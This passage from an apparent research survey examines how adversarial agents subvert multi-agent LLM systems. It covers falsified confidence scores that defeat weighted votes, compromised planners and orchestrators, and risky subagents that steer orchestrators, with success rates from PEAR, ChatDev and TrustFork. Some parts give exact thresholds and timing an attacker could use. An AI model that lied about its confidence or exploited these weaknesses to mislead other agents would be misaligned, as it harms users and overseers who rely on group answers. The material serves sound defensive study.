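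Under the mean rule, honest agents can also defeat the liar's answer by agreeing with it at lower confidence. If agents 5 and 6 mistakenly answer 15 with a confidence of 0.50, the mean for 15 drops to 0.67 and 12 wins. An attacker who only wants the group to be wrong does better to choose an answer that nobody else gives, such as 17, because its mean stays at 1.0.

Under log-odds weights, the six honest agents have combined odds of 4⁶ = 4096 to 1, so agent 7 outweighs them if it reports a confidence above 4096/4097, or about 0.99976. A report of 0.99 outweighs three of the honest agents, 0.999 outweighs four, and 0.9999 outweighs all six. With four possible answers, agent 7 needs odds above 995,328 to 1. A report of exactly 1.0 has infinite log-odds, so it exceeds any such threshold.

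The formula of Ai and colleagues gives the same threshold of 4096/4097, which is reasonable when the reported confidence is accurate. If an agent really makes fewer than one mistake in 4097 answers, its answer is stronger evidence than the other six combined, and the group should follow it. But an agent can report that accuracy without evidence, and verifying it would take thousands of checked answers. An honest but overconfident agent that reports 1.0 does the same damage as a dishonest one. If two agents report 1.0 for different answers, the *CGES* formula gives every answer a score of zero.

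*CGES* adds another vulnerability because it stops collecting answers once the leading one is probable enough. After one report, the probability of the leading answer equals the confidence stated in that report. If a group of separate agents used this procedure with a threshold of 0.95 and asked agent 7 first, a report of 0.96 would end the vote before any honest agent had answered.

The sum rule holds because agent 7 can count for at most 1.0/0.80 = 1.25 honest votes. Common refinements undo this protection. A filter that discards every answer below 0.85 removes all six honest agents and leaves only agent 7. The exponential weights in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* fail if T is below about 0.11. At T = 0.1, agent 7's vote weighs 7.4 times as much as an honest one.

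ReConcile's steps are less safe than the table suggests. If the honest agents report 0.60 instead of 0.80, their weights add up to only 0.6, and agent 7 wins with 1.0. Under the plain sum, they would still lead by 3.6 to 1.0. ReConcile's usual group of three is even more vulnerable, because two honest agents at 0.85 have a combined weight of 1.0, so a single liar ties with them.

Chen and colleagues tried other steps, including a set whose lowest weight was 0.3 instead of 0.1. With that set, six honest agents at 0.60 would outvote the liar by 1.8 to 1.0. Accuracy with these weights was 77% on StrategyQA and 84% on GSM8K math problems, compared with 79% and 85% for the steps they chose. They wanted accuracy among honest agents, but a designer who also worried about lying might accept a loss of one or two percentage points.

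### Honest disagreement makes the attack cheaper

The examples so far assumed that the honest agents all agree. In the original mix, agents 1 to 4 answer 12, while agents 5 and 6 mistakenly answer 15. If all six report 0.80, the log-odds rule gives 12 a factor of 4⁴ and 15 a factor of 4² before agent 7 votes. The liar now needs odds above 16, or a confidence above 0.94. Each honest agent that switches from the right answer to the liar's answer cuts the required odds by a factor of 16, because the right answer loses a factor of 4 and the liar's answer gains one.

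The plain sum still returns 12, by 3.2 to 2.6. ReConcile's steps produce a tie at 2.0. If agent 5 reports a slightly higher confidence of 0.90 in its wrong answer, that answer wins 2.3 to 2.0.

Disagreement among the honest agents helps agent 7 even if none of them chooses its answer, 15. Suppose there are four possible answers and the six honest agents split into pairs behind 12, 13 and 14. Each rival answer then has only two agents behind it, and the odds agent 7 needs to report fall from nearly a million to 48, a confidence of about 0.98. Under the sum rule, 15 still loses to each pair by 1.6 to 1.0. But if all six honest agents give different answers, each answer scores only 0.80 and agent 7 wins alone.

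Doubt among the honest agents has a similar effect. If there are two possible answers and six honest agents agree on 12 but report a confidence of only 0.60, their combined odds are about 11 to 1, so one adversarial agent can outweigh them by reporting 0.92 for the other answer. An adversarial agent that can choose when to lie should therefore wait for a hard question with many plausible answers, where honest agents are both scattered and unsure, and it can answer everything else correctly.

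### What a cap on the weights achieves

A designer can limit the damage by capping reported confidence. With log-odds weights and a cap of 0.95, agent 7 has odds of at most 19, enough to outweigh two honest agents at 0.80 (combined odds of 16) but not three (64). This protects the group when all six honest agents agree, but not when they split four to two, because the majority's net odds are then only 16. A cap of 0.90 limits agent 7's odds to 9, which protects the group in both cases.

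A lower ceiling also reduces the influence of honest agents with good reason to be confident. In the earlier case where only agents 1 and 2 find the correct answer, 12, suppose they report 0.99 and the other five report 0.60 for 15. Log-odds weights return 12 with no ceiling or a ceiling of 0.90, but 15 with a ceiling of 0.70. The plain sum without a ceiling also returns 15, by 3.0 to 1.98.

A rule that uses only answers and scores cannot let an informed minority overrule the rest without letting a dishonest minority do the same. If the seven messages were the same but 15 were correct and agents 1 and 2 were lying, any rule that returned the right answer in the honest case would return the wrong one, because its inputs would be identical. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as a check of the reasoning or a record of past answers.

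*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies a panel in which up to k experts may be liars who know the truth, see everyone else's report and collude. When each expert can report only "high" or "low" and the share of liars is small enough, the best method is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. This minimizes the forecast's worst-case shortfall, in absolute error, against an ideal observer who knows how the truthful reports relate to the facts. The shortfall depends on the share of liars, not on the size of the panel.

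That guarantee covers reports in which nobody can overstate their confidence, since every "high" counts the same. When Guo and Kong allow a wider range of reports and of relationships between experts' information, they find that a small group of adversaries can attack the aggregate effectively. For LLM groups, this favors coarse reports over fine ones. Agent 7 gets one vote if the group accepts only answers, and each confidence level the group adds gives it another way to lie.

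### Copying a more confident neighbor

Before CP-WBFT applies the mean rule, each agent compares its confidence with its neighbors' and adopts the answer of one that reports a higher score. In the seven-agent example, if everyone can read everyone's messages, all six honest agents see 15 reported with a confidence of 1.0 and switch to it from 12. All seven agents then vote for 15.

Copying is worse than a bad counting rule. If the maximum rule returns 15, the six honest answers are still on record, and a majority recount can recover 12. After copying, any rule that uses only the final answers returns 15, including majority vote and the sum rule. An outside observer sees unanimous agreement, which would normally be a reason to trust the result. The fix is to keep the agents' first answers and count those.

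How fast the error spreads depends on the topology, meaning which agents can message each other. Suppose the seven agents form a ring, and an agent that copies an answer also copies its confidence score. After one round, agents 1 and 6 have switched to 15, but the correct answer still leads four to three. After two rounds, 15 leads five to two, and after three rounds all seven agents hold it. If agent 7 instead sits at the center of a star, with all messages passing through it, all the other agents switch to 15 in one round.

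Copying the most confident agent would discard evidence even if nobody lied. Suppose agent 7 honestly believes the answer is 15, with a confidence of 0.85. If errors are independent and confidence scores are accurate, the odds in favor of 12 are 4096 to 5.7, or about 720 to 1. Yet each of the other six agents compares its own 0.80 with agent 7's 0.85 and switches to 15. This would make sense if there were only two agents, but each of the six ignores the five others that independently agree with it.

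Other systems leave the decision to the receiving agent. In ReConcile's discussion rounds, each agent reads the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores before revising its own answer, so a false score can influence the honest agents first and then the weighted vote. In one variant of the method by Elahi and colleagues, when two agents' confidence levels are far apart, the more confident agent presents its reasoning and the other reconsiders. The listener changes its answer only if its own confidence rises by more than a learned threshold. This check uses the listener's own assessment and is much harder to exploit than automatic copying. However, the sender's score still determines who speaks, so an agent that reports a high enough false score can present its reasoning without having to consider the other agent's.

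### Proper scoring rules

If agents can gain from overstating their confidence, an obvious remedy is to penalize overstatement. A scoring rule rates a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. One proper rule, the Brier score, penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between its reported confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

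Suppose an agent believes its answer has an 80% chance of being right. If it reports 0.80, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it reports 1.0, its penalty is 0 when right and 1 when wrong, so its expected penalty is 0.20. Reporting 0.60 also gives an expected penalty of 0.20. In general, if an agent's real belief is p, falsely reporting r adds (r − p)² to its expected penalty.

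Some plausible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose an agent that reports confidence r wins r points when right and loses r points when wrong. An agent with an 80% chance of being right then expects 0.8r − 0.2r = 0.6r points, so it does best by reporting 1.0. Honest agents would learn to exaggerate under such a rule.

Proper scoring rules make honesty the best strategy if the agent cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a forecaster who also cares about the decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 50%, and the forecaster believes it is 40%. Reporting 51% adds only 0.11²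 = 0.0121 to the expected Brier penalty, so the forecaster gains by lying if the kickback is worth more than that.

Boutilier proposes a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the decision, so that the forecaster again does best overall by reporting honestly. To calculate it, the decision maker has to know how much each decision is worth to the forecaster. If the decision maker knows this only roughly, Boutilier's method can limit how far the report strays from the truth and how much worse the decision is as a result, but it generally can't guarantee a truthful report.

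An adversarial agent is far outside these limits. Its operator wants the group to return 15, and nobody else knows how much that result is worth to the operator. If agent 7 is certain that 15 is wrong and reports 1.0 anyway, it receives the largest possible Brier penalty, which is only one point. This penalty deters the operator only if it takes away something the operator values, such as a deposit or future influence. An operator who can register a new agent may not value the old one's score at all.

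The penalty also requires knowing the correct answer. Ai and colleagues point out that this is often unrealistic, as when LLMs label data and nobody learns the true labels. Scoring the agents against the group's own answer would be worse. If the group accepts agent 7's answer of 15, agent 7's report of 1.0 earns a perfect score, while each honest agent that reported 0.80 confidence in 12 receives a penalty of 0.64.

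### Why calibration doesn't stop a liar

Calibration corrects honest errors in self-reported confidence. A developer uses past answers to fit a function that maps each agent's stated confidence to how often the agent was right. If an agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.95, the function replaces 0.95 with 0.80. This helps a weighted vote as long as the agent keeps producing its scores in the same way, but an adversarial agent can change how it produces them at any time.

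Elahi and colleagues use a calibration formula that converts a raw score p to the log-odds a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c. They fit a, b and c to validation data, keeping a and b at least zero. The formula never reverses the order of two scores from the same agent. If b is above zero, a raw score of exactly 1.0 stays at 1.0, so its log-odds weight is still infinite unless the software limits it.

Elahi and colleagues also multiply the combined log-odds by a shared factor below 1 to correct for agents that repeat one another's evidence. This makes the system's final confidence more accurate but doesn't change which answer it chooses, so in a larger group a shared factor would not change what agent 7 has to report to win.

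A cruder method replaces each score with the agent's past success rate at that score. This restrains the liar somewhat, because an agent's record limits its weight. If agent 7 has been right on 95 of the 100 occasions when it reported 1.0, its next 1.0 counts as 0.95 and outweighs only two honest agents at 0.80.

Even a perfectly calibrated agent can be adversarial. Suppose an agent reports 0.99 confidence on each of 1000 questions and gets 990 right. The ten it gets wrong may be the ten its operator cared about, and an average over all 1000 can't reveal that.

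*Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bases each agent's weight on its graded past work instead of its self-reported confidence. Agent 7 can no longer raise its weight by reporting a confidence of 1.0. It has to give good answers first, but it can still use the weight it gains to support a bad one.

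## Experiments with compromised planners, orchestrators and hub agents

In the voting systems discussed so far, a formula determines each agent's influence. Many LLM systems don't hold votes, and a planner, an orchestrator or a hub agent (one that relays most of the messages) gets its influence from its place in the system. In several experiments that corrupt one agent at a time, corrupting the agent in charge usually does the most harm, but the attacker's advantage from targeting it ranges from about 80 percentage points to nothing. A corrupted subordinate can also get the result it wants by winning the trust of an honest orchestrator.

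### Rank in a simulated software company

In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an early claim that an agent's influence rises with its rank. They mainly tested ChatDev, a system in which LLM agents play the staff of a software company and develop a program in stages. An automated tool rewrote one agent's role description so that the agent would accept harmful requests while still appearing to do its normal job. The researchers then sent the system harmful requests and recorded how often it failed to refuse and how often its output set out the harmful behavior in full.

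| Agent attacked | No refusal | Fully harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Chief product officer | 80.6% | 20.8% |
| Chief executive officer | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| Chief technology officer | 68.1% | 18.1% |
| Programmer | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| Reviewer | 0% | 0% |

The three executives did far more damage than the programmer or the reviewer. But ChatDev is a pipeline, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on its final stages tend to fail because earlier stages have already stopped the work. If honest executives refuse a harmful request, a corrupted reviewer never receives anything to review. The reviewer's 0% is therefore weak evidence of what it could do to an ordinary project, where it might approve code with a security hole.

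In a second test, the attack rewrote the description of a whole stage. It got past refusal 90.3% of the time for design and 73.6% for coding, but never for testing or documentation. Both results could be explained equally well by an agent's rank or by how early it acts. Separating the two explanations would take a system in which a senior agent acts late or a junior agent acts early.

### Attacking the planner or the executor

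*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler system with two agents, a planner and an executor. The planner reads the user's request and writes a list of steps. It may look at the state of the environment, such as an account or a calendar, but can't change it. The executor has the tools, carries out the steps and reports back, and the planner can then revise the plan. The executor is told to follow the plan faithfully and in order, but isn't asked to judge whether the plan is a good idea.

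The benchmark has 84 ordinary tasks adapted from AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark. They cover banking, workplace messaging, travel booking and office work. A typical task is to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. Dong and colleagues added 120 attack tasks with three kinds of goal: leaking private data, exhausting the system with endless work, and taking harmful actions such as locking a user out of an account.

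To compare the two roles, they combined the ordinary tasks with the harmful and privacy attacks, which gave 1,680 pairs. They then inserted the attack text at one of five points and used a program to check whether the attack had succeeded. Three of the points were messages passing through the system, and the other two were the standing instructions (system prompts) of the planner and the executor. One system had GPT-5-mini as planner and GPT-5-nano as executor. The other used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. The success rates for harmful actions were:

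| Where the attack text goes | GPT system | Gemini system |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The planner's message to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's report to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| The planner's standing instructions | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| The executor's standing instructions | 70.9% | 85.2% |

The planner is by far the better target in the GPT system. In the Gemini system, it is better by about three points for messages and no better for standing instructions. The Gemini result better isolates the effect of role because both agents run the same model. In the GPT system, the planner runs the larger model, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the two models react to planted text.

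The agent's role made more difference to leaks of private data. In the GPT system, attacks on the planner's first input succeeded 72.7% of the time, compared with 53% to 57% for the other two messages. In the Gemini system, corrupting the planner's standing instructions succeeded 76.8% of the time and corrupting the executor's 63.2%, even though the model was the same. This may be because many harmful actions take only one or two tool calls, which an executor can make alone, while gathering data from several places and sending it out is easier with a plan. Dong and colleagues suggest more generally that a corrupted planner distorts how the whole task is broken down, and that the error carries through every later step.

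Dong and colleagues count the executor's report as an attack on the executor, but the planner reads it. An attacker who controls only the executor, at the bottom of the system, can write this report. In the GPT system, this late message to the planner worked 76.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the message to the executor. In the Gemini system, it worked less often than the message to the executor, but in both systems it changed what the system did more than three-quarters of the time.

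For comparison, Dong and colleagues also sent the harmful attack tasks to the same two systems as if they came from the user, and the tasks succeeded 85.0% of the time with GPT and 83.5% with Gemini. An attacker who plants text in the planner's input therefore gains roughly the control that a user already has. Most of the weakness is that these models readily carry out harmful requests from anybody, and the planner does little to filter them.

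The results also weaken the claim that low-ranking agents hardly matter. Attacks on ChatDev's programmer got past refusal 7% of the time, while attacks on PEAR's executor succeeded at least 60% of the time when the goal was a harmful action. The models, attacks and measures differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But PEAR's executor is the only agent that can send an email or move money, so an attacker who controls it can do a lot of damage without controlling the leader or persuading any other agent.

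### Weak agents in central positions

A weak leader can also harm the system without any attack. Dong and colleagues tested this by swapping weaker models into each role and counting completed tasks. With GPT-5-mini as both planner and executor, the system completed 70.2% of tasks. Replacing the executor with the smaller GPT-5-nano barely changed the rate (71.8%), but replacing the planner with it cut the rate to 48.7%.

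The rate was 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. It fell to 40.8% when the older Gemini 2.0 Flash was the executor and to 33.8% when it was the planner. In both model families, a weak planner lowered the rate more than a weak executor did, though for Gemini the difference was only 7 percentage points.

In a version of the test that allowed more rounds of planning, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano completed 65.6% of tasks when neither agent could see earlier steps. Giving the planner a memory raised this to 81.0%, and also giving the executor one added almost nothing (81.6%). The planner's position matters because it keeps track of the task. When its record of events is wrong, the executor has little information with which to correct it.

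Zheng and colleagues compared malicious agents' positions in a star network, where six outer agents exchange messages only with a hub. Their results look like strong evidence that a malicious hub is dangerous. With six of the seven agents labeled malicious, 34.29% of the agents' final answers to safety questions were correct when the hub was one of the six, compared with 94.29% when the hub was the only agent not labeled malicious. On arithmetic, the figures were 74.29% and 87.14%.

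However, the "malicious" agents were again just the weaker model, and the prompts asked all seven agents to answer helpfully. Both conditions contain the same agents, with the one strong agent on the outside in the "malicious hub" condition and at the hub in the "malicious leaves" condition. The comparison therefore tests whether a good answer spreads better from the center than from the outside.

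It does, at least on the safety questions. These came from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. When the strong agent is the hub, all six weak agents read its answer directly. When it is on the outside, its answer reaches the other five only if the weak hub adopts it and passes it on.

| | Initial answers right | Final answers right | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|
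| Safety, strong agent outside | 22.9% | 34.3% | 1 of 10 |
| Safety, strong agent at the hub | 34.3% | 94.3% | 9 of 10 |
| Arithmetic, strong agent outside | 71.4% | 74.3% | 8 of 10 |
| Arithmetic, strong agent at the hub | 64.3% | 87.1% | 9 of 10 |

Each test used only ten questions, and the group's answer differed on only one arithmetic question. The gap on safety questions is too large to dismiss in the same way, but the two conditions also had different starting scores, with 16 of 70 answers correct in one and 24 in the other.

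Adding CP-WBFT, in which agents copy more confident neighbors, shows the effect of distance. With the version that reads confidence from a model's internal states, 28.6% of final answers were right when the strong agent was on the outside. That is two agents in seven, presumably the strong agent and the hub that had copied it. When the strong agent was at the hub, all seven were right.

A lying hub would probably spread a wrong answer just as efficiently, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test one. It could also do things that a weak hub doesn't, such as withholding the strong agent's answer or telling each outer agent something different.

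### How a subagent can steer an honest orchestrator

If an orchestrator is difficult to attack, an attacker can instead corrupt an agent that it trusts. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called TrustFork to study this. An honest orchestrator can't change any files itself, so it has to complete a task through four subagents. One subagent has a private goal that makes its advice dangerous, and the other three serve the user. The danger comes from material in the task, such as a web page with planted instructions or an installed add-on that contains a destructive script.

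The orchestrator may see a label for each subagent. Depending on the task, the label gives the subagent's model, its tier (an expensive "frontier" model or a cheaper "efficient" one), or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The labels are true in some tasks, false in others and absent in the rest.

In one run, a user asks for more disk space, and the installed cleaning script deletes every cache directory. The orchestrator gives the job to a model falsely labeled as a member of the orchestrator's model family. The subagent that really belongs to that family only inspects the script, and another checks the work after the deletion.

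Mao and colleagues ran eight orchestrator models under up to three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and subagents. This gave 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. An LLM judge scored the runs, and on a sample of 96 it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the risky subagent had kept control despite contrary evidence. The effects of reversing the family labels, for the eight systems under the OpenCode harness, were:

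| | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtains the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky subagent receives part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| The orchestrator adopts the risky response | 55.4% | 70.4% |
| The risky response governs what gets done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

These rows can't all describe the same set of tasks, because an orchestrator can't adopt a response more often than it obtains one. The changes within each row are still informative. The largest change is in how often the orchestrator receives the risky advice. The change in what the system finally does is much smaller, at about seven percentage points.

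Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the label alone, but their design makes that hard to establish. Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for each combination of seven label settings, three harmful goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult. The models behind the four labels also vary among four line-ups, and each task has a fixed line-up. Tasks with true labels can therefore differ from tasks with false labels in their models as well.

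The examples that Mao and colleagues print differ in this way. In one pair, the risky subagent also moves from last to first on the list, which could by itself make the orchestrator more likely to call it. Such differences may explain part of the jump from 25.9% to 74.6%.

A test that removed the labels gives more direct evidence. With one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3, hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses, and the orchestrator missed the main security risk less often in all three. So labels do seem to affect how orchestrators handle risk. Their effect on the final damage is much less clear. Mao and colleagues score it from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more harm, and compare three defenses:

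| Defense | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Certify that the labels are true | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before each change | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

No defense lowered the harm score in all three harnesses. Certifying the labels raised the score in all three, most in OpenCode. A certificate can prove which model is behind a label but not that the model's goal is harmless, and it may make the orchestrator trust a risky subagent more. Signatures in the Byzantine generals problem have the same limit.

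### When a warning comes too late

In TrustFork, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response an average of 72.0% of the time after another subagent had contradicted it, with a range of 48% to 100% across the 16 systems. Such contradictions were uncommon. When the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks under OpenCode produced no evidence against any response. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs, less than 3% of the total, in which the orchestrator continued to rely on a risky response after a contradiction.

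Requiring the orchestrator to consult all four subagents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5% among tasks in which at least one subagent gave such advice. But the share of tasks in which the risk propagated fell by only five percentage points, from 28.6%. The extra responses raised the share of tasks with evidence against the risky advice from 16.2% to 35.2%, and also raised the share with evidence in its favor from 39.0% to 64.5%.

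The timing of the orchestrator's correction seems to matter more. When all four subagents responded and one of them contradicted the risky advice, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterward. Agents in a debate can correct a bad early answer by voting again, but an orchestrator can't restore a deleted file that way. Of the dangerous actions that subagents completed, 96.1% left lasting damage.

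The harness also affects whether a warning arrives in time. A safer response reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every subagent the orchestrator requested. In one OpenClaw run, the orchestrator asked one subagent to inspect an archive and another to install it. The first subagent hit a usage limit and never reported back. The second installed the archive, and the orchestrator then confirmed only that the files were in place.

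Checks before action were correspondingly rarer under OpenClaw, occurring in 19.0% of tasks compared with 46.8% under OpenCode. Requiring a check doesn't fully solve this if the evidence never reaches the orchestrator. Required checks also increased the average task time under OpenCode from 153 seconds to 341.

Corrections from a different model family looked more effective. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of tasks after a correction from another family, compared with 24.0% after one from its own. This evidence is only suggestive because the two groups of tasks also differed in which subagent the orchestrator consulted first. It had started with the risky subagent in 61.2% of the same-family cases and 23.6% of the others, so it may already have been more committed to the risky response in the same-family cases.

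Mao and colleagues also told some risky subagents to follow the attack planted in the task and others to seek authority by sounding confident and offering superficial confirmation. The first group attempted a dangerous action in 42.2% of tasks and the second in 37.1%. Sounding confident was evidently enough to get dangerous work, but it was no more effective than following the planted instructions.

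### Whether stronger models resist better

Dong and colleagues report that the systems that completed more ordinary tasks were also easier to attack. They attribute this to instruction-following, because a model that follows instructions better is also more likely to follow an attacker's. They tested three pairs of models from each family by sending harmful requests in the user's name, and did not attack a particular role.

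| Planner and executor | Tasks completed | Harmful actions | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 69.4% | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 71.8% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 72.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles | 64.2% | 87.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles | 64.4% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 69.0% | 93.0% | 80.5% |

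Data leaks follow the claimed pattern in both families. Harmful actions follow it only loosely, because the GPT pair with the most was second in completed tasks. The GPT pairs also differ by less than three points in completed tasks, which is within the margin of error. "More capable" here doesn't mean "larger", since GPT-5 did slightly better with the smallest executor than with the middle one.

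In TrustFork's OpenCode experiments, by contrast, the frontier orchestrator had a lower harm score than the efficient one in all four model families: 20.5 versus 27.6 for GPT, 12.6 versus 13.6 for Kimi, 17.9 versus 34.3 for GLM, and 17.6 versus 31.3 for MiniMax. The efficient orchestrators were also slower to revise their conclusions after new evidence.

The two findings may both be right, because the benchmarks test different skills. An attack in PEAR is an instruction, and a model that is good at following instructions will carry it out well. An orchestrator in TrustFork must weigh conflicting reports from its subagents, and better judgment helps with that. A designer who picks a stronger model to lead should therefore expect it to be better at spotting bad subagents, but shouldn't assume that it will refuse malicious instructions.

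### Elected leaders

Leaders can also help groups of agents. In a simulation from April 2026, LLM agents shared a resource that they could exhaust if each acted only in its own interest, and some groups elected a leader from candidates with different personas and agendas. Elected leadership raised social welfare scores by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. A designer who removed the leader to guard against adversarial leaders would give up these gains.

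The gains measure how elected leadership affects cooperation, but not what happens when an attacker runs for leader. The obvious attack is to promise restraint, win, and then let allies drain the resource. No published experiment appears to have included a deliberately adversarial candidate in a leadership election among LLM agents.

The closest evidence comes from TrustFork, where the orchestrator in effect appoints a subagent based on its credentials. Reversing the tier labels increased how often the orchestrator consulted the risky subagent first, from 12.3% to 33.9% of tasks. The doubts about the models behind the labels apply here too. Voters who read candidates' claims about themselves might make the same mistake, or several voters might catch what a single orchestrator misses.

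An experiment could settle this by giving one of seven candidates a hidden goal. If the voters learn nothing useful from the campaign, that candidate should win about one election in seven. A higher rate would mean campaigning helps the adversary. The damage would then depend on how long the group takes to notice and whether it can remove a leader before the next election.

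## Experiments with falsified confidence scores

An adversarial agent doesn't need a central position to mislead the group if the other agents defer to high confidence scores. Zheng and colleagues tested CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerant consensus) with weak agents that reported their confidence honestly, and the scheme reached perfect accuracy. When Lee and colleagues added one agent that lied about its confidence, accuracy fell to zero on one set of questions.

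### How CP-WBFT measures confidence

CP-WBFT can get its confidence scores from a prompt or from a model's internal states. With the prompted score, each agent ends its reply with a number from 0.00 to 1.00, on a scale that the prompt divides into five bands. On a math problem, a number below 0.2 means that the agent can't tell which approach is right or has serious trouble with the calculation, and a number above 0.8 means that it is certain and has verified its solution. On safety questions, the number instead measures how sure the agent is that it should answer at all, so an agent can report 0.95 without having judged the quality of its answer.

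The hidden-state probe estimates an agent's confidence from the model's internal state rather than from the agent's own report. As a model writes, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, typically 4,096 of them. The probe averages one layer's lists over the whole answer, compresses the average to 256 numbers and passes the result to a small classifier. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on answers labeled right or wrong, and its output, between 0 and 1, becomes the agent's confidence. Each model needs its own probe. The best probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones 84% to 85% of the time on GSM8K math problems and 93% to 95% of the time on the safety questions of XSTest.

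With either kind of score, agents then copy neighbors whose scores are strictly higher than their own, and the group returns the answer with the highest mean confidence.

### Six weak agents and one strong one

Zheng and colleagues' best results come from complete graphs, in which every agent reads every other agent's messages. With six weak agents and one strong one, they found:

| Questions | Source of the score | Agents right at the start | Agents right at the end | Group right |
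|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Prompt | 70.0% | 90.0% | 9 of 10 |
| GSM8K | Hidden states | 14.3% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| XSTest | Prompt | 25.7% | 30.0% | 3 of 10 |
| XSTest | Hidden states | 14.3% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| CommonsenseQA | Prompt | 41.4% | 50.0% | 5 of 10 |
| CommonsenseQA | Hidden states | 14.3% | 100% | 10 of 10 |

The starting value of 14.3% is one agent in seven. For the hidden-state tests, Zheng and colleagues picked questions that LLaMA 3.1 answers correctly and LLaMA 3 gets wrong, so the six weak agents always started with a wrong answer. All six ran the same model with the same random seed and presumably gave the same answer with the same score. Each question then depends on one comparison between the strong agent's score and the weak agents' shared score, and the strong agent won all 30. Zheng and colleagues also got 100% on GSM8K and XSTest with 14 weak agents and one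 strong one, but eight more copies of the same weak agent hardly make the test harder.

The perfect result on CommonsenseQA is better than expected from the probes' accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same model, the ten most accurate probes for each model ranked the right answer higher at most 72% of the time. At that rate, ten correct rankings in a row would happen less than 4% of the time. The result is possibly due to comparing scores from two different probes. If the strong model's probe always gives higher scores than the other probe, the strong agent wins every comparison, whether or not its probe can tell right answers from wrong ones.

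The prompted score did much worse, even though its "Byzantine" agents often answered correctly. If the strong agent got every GSM8K problem right, a starting average of 70% means the six weak agents were right about 65% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a pilot with the same models and questions but without confidence scores. Agents read their neighbors' answers and revised their own. On complete graphs, those groups got nine of ten math problems and eight of ten safety questions right. With prompted scores, the groups got nine math problems and three safety questions right. Ten questions are too few to measure the loss precisely, but the prompted scores clearly didn't help, even though no agent falsified its score.

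In the hidden-state version of CP-WBFT, a few agents can also determine the group's answer. When Zheng and colleagues arranged 15 agents in a chain, only two held the right answer at the end, yet the group returned it every time. This helps when the two agents are right, but two agents with high scores and a wrong answer would have overruled the other 13 just as easily.

### One agent that reports 1.0

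Like the running example, most of the groups that Lee and colleagues tested have four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversarial one. In every round, the adversarial agent sends a stored reply that a weak model gave to a query unlike the test questions, and it reports a confidence of 1.0.

For HMMT-25, a set of competition math problems, Lee and colleagues used three adversarial agents and four running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026. On complete graphs, the average accuracy of all seven agents under CP-WBFT changed as follows:

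| Questions | Strong model | Weak model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 69.0% | 14.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6% | 45.5% |
| Five commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.7% | 34.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 0.0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 57.1% | 5.7% |

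These averages include the adversarial agents, so if those agents are always wrong, the highest possible average is about 86% with one of them and 57% with three. On HMMT-25, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every problem correctly before they exchanged messages, but only 10% afterward. A majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%, because the four correct agents would have outvoted the three adversarial ones.

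The damage on MATH-500 was much smaller, partly because the adversarial agent was more accurate there. The published averages imply that it was right on about 35% of these problems, compared with none on AIME 2025. The honest agents ended at 47%, so honest answers must have prevailed on some problems, since always copying the adversarial agent would have left them at 35% too. An honest agent that reports a confidence of 1.0 doesn't copy anyone, because the rule requires a strictly higher score. Overconfidence would therefore protect an agent here, although it usually makes confidence scores less useful.

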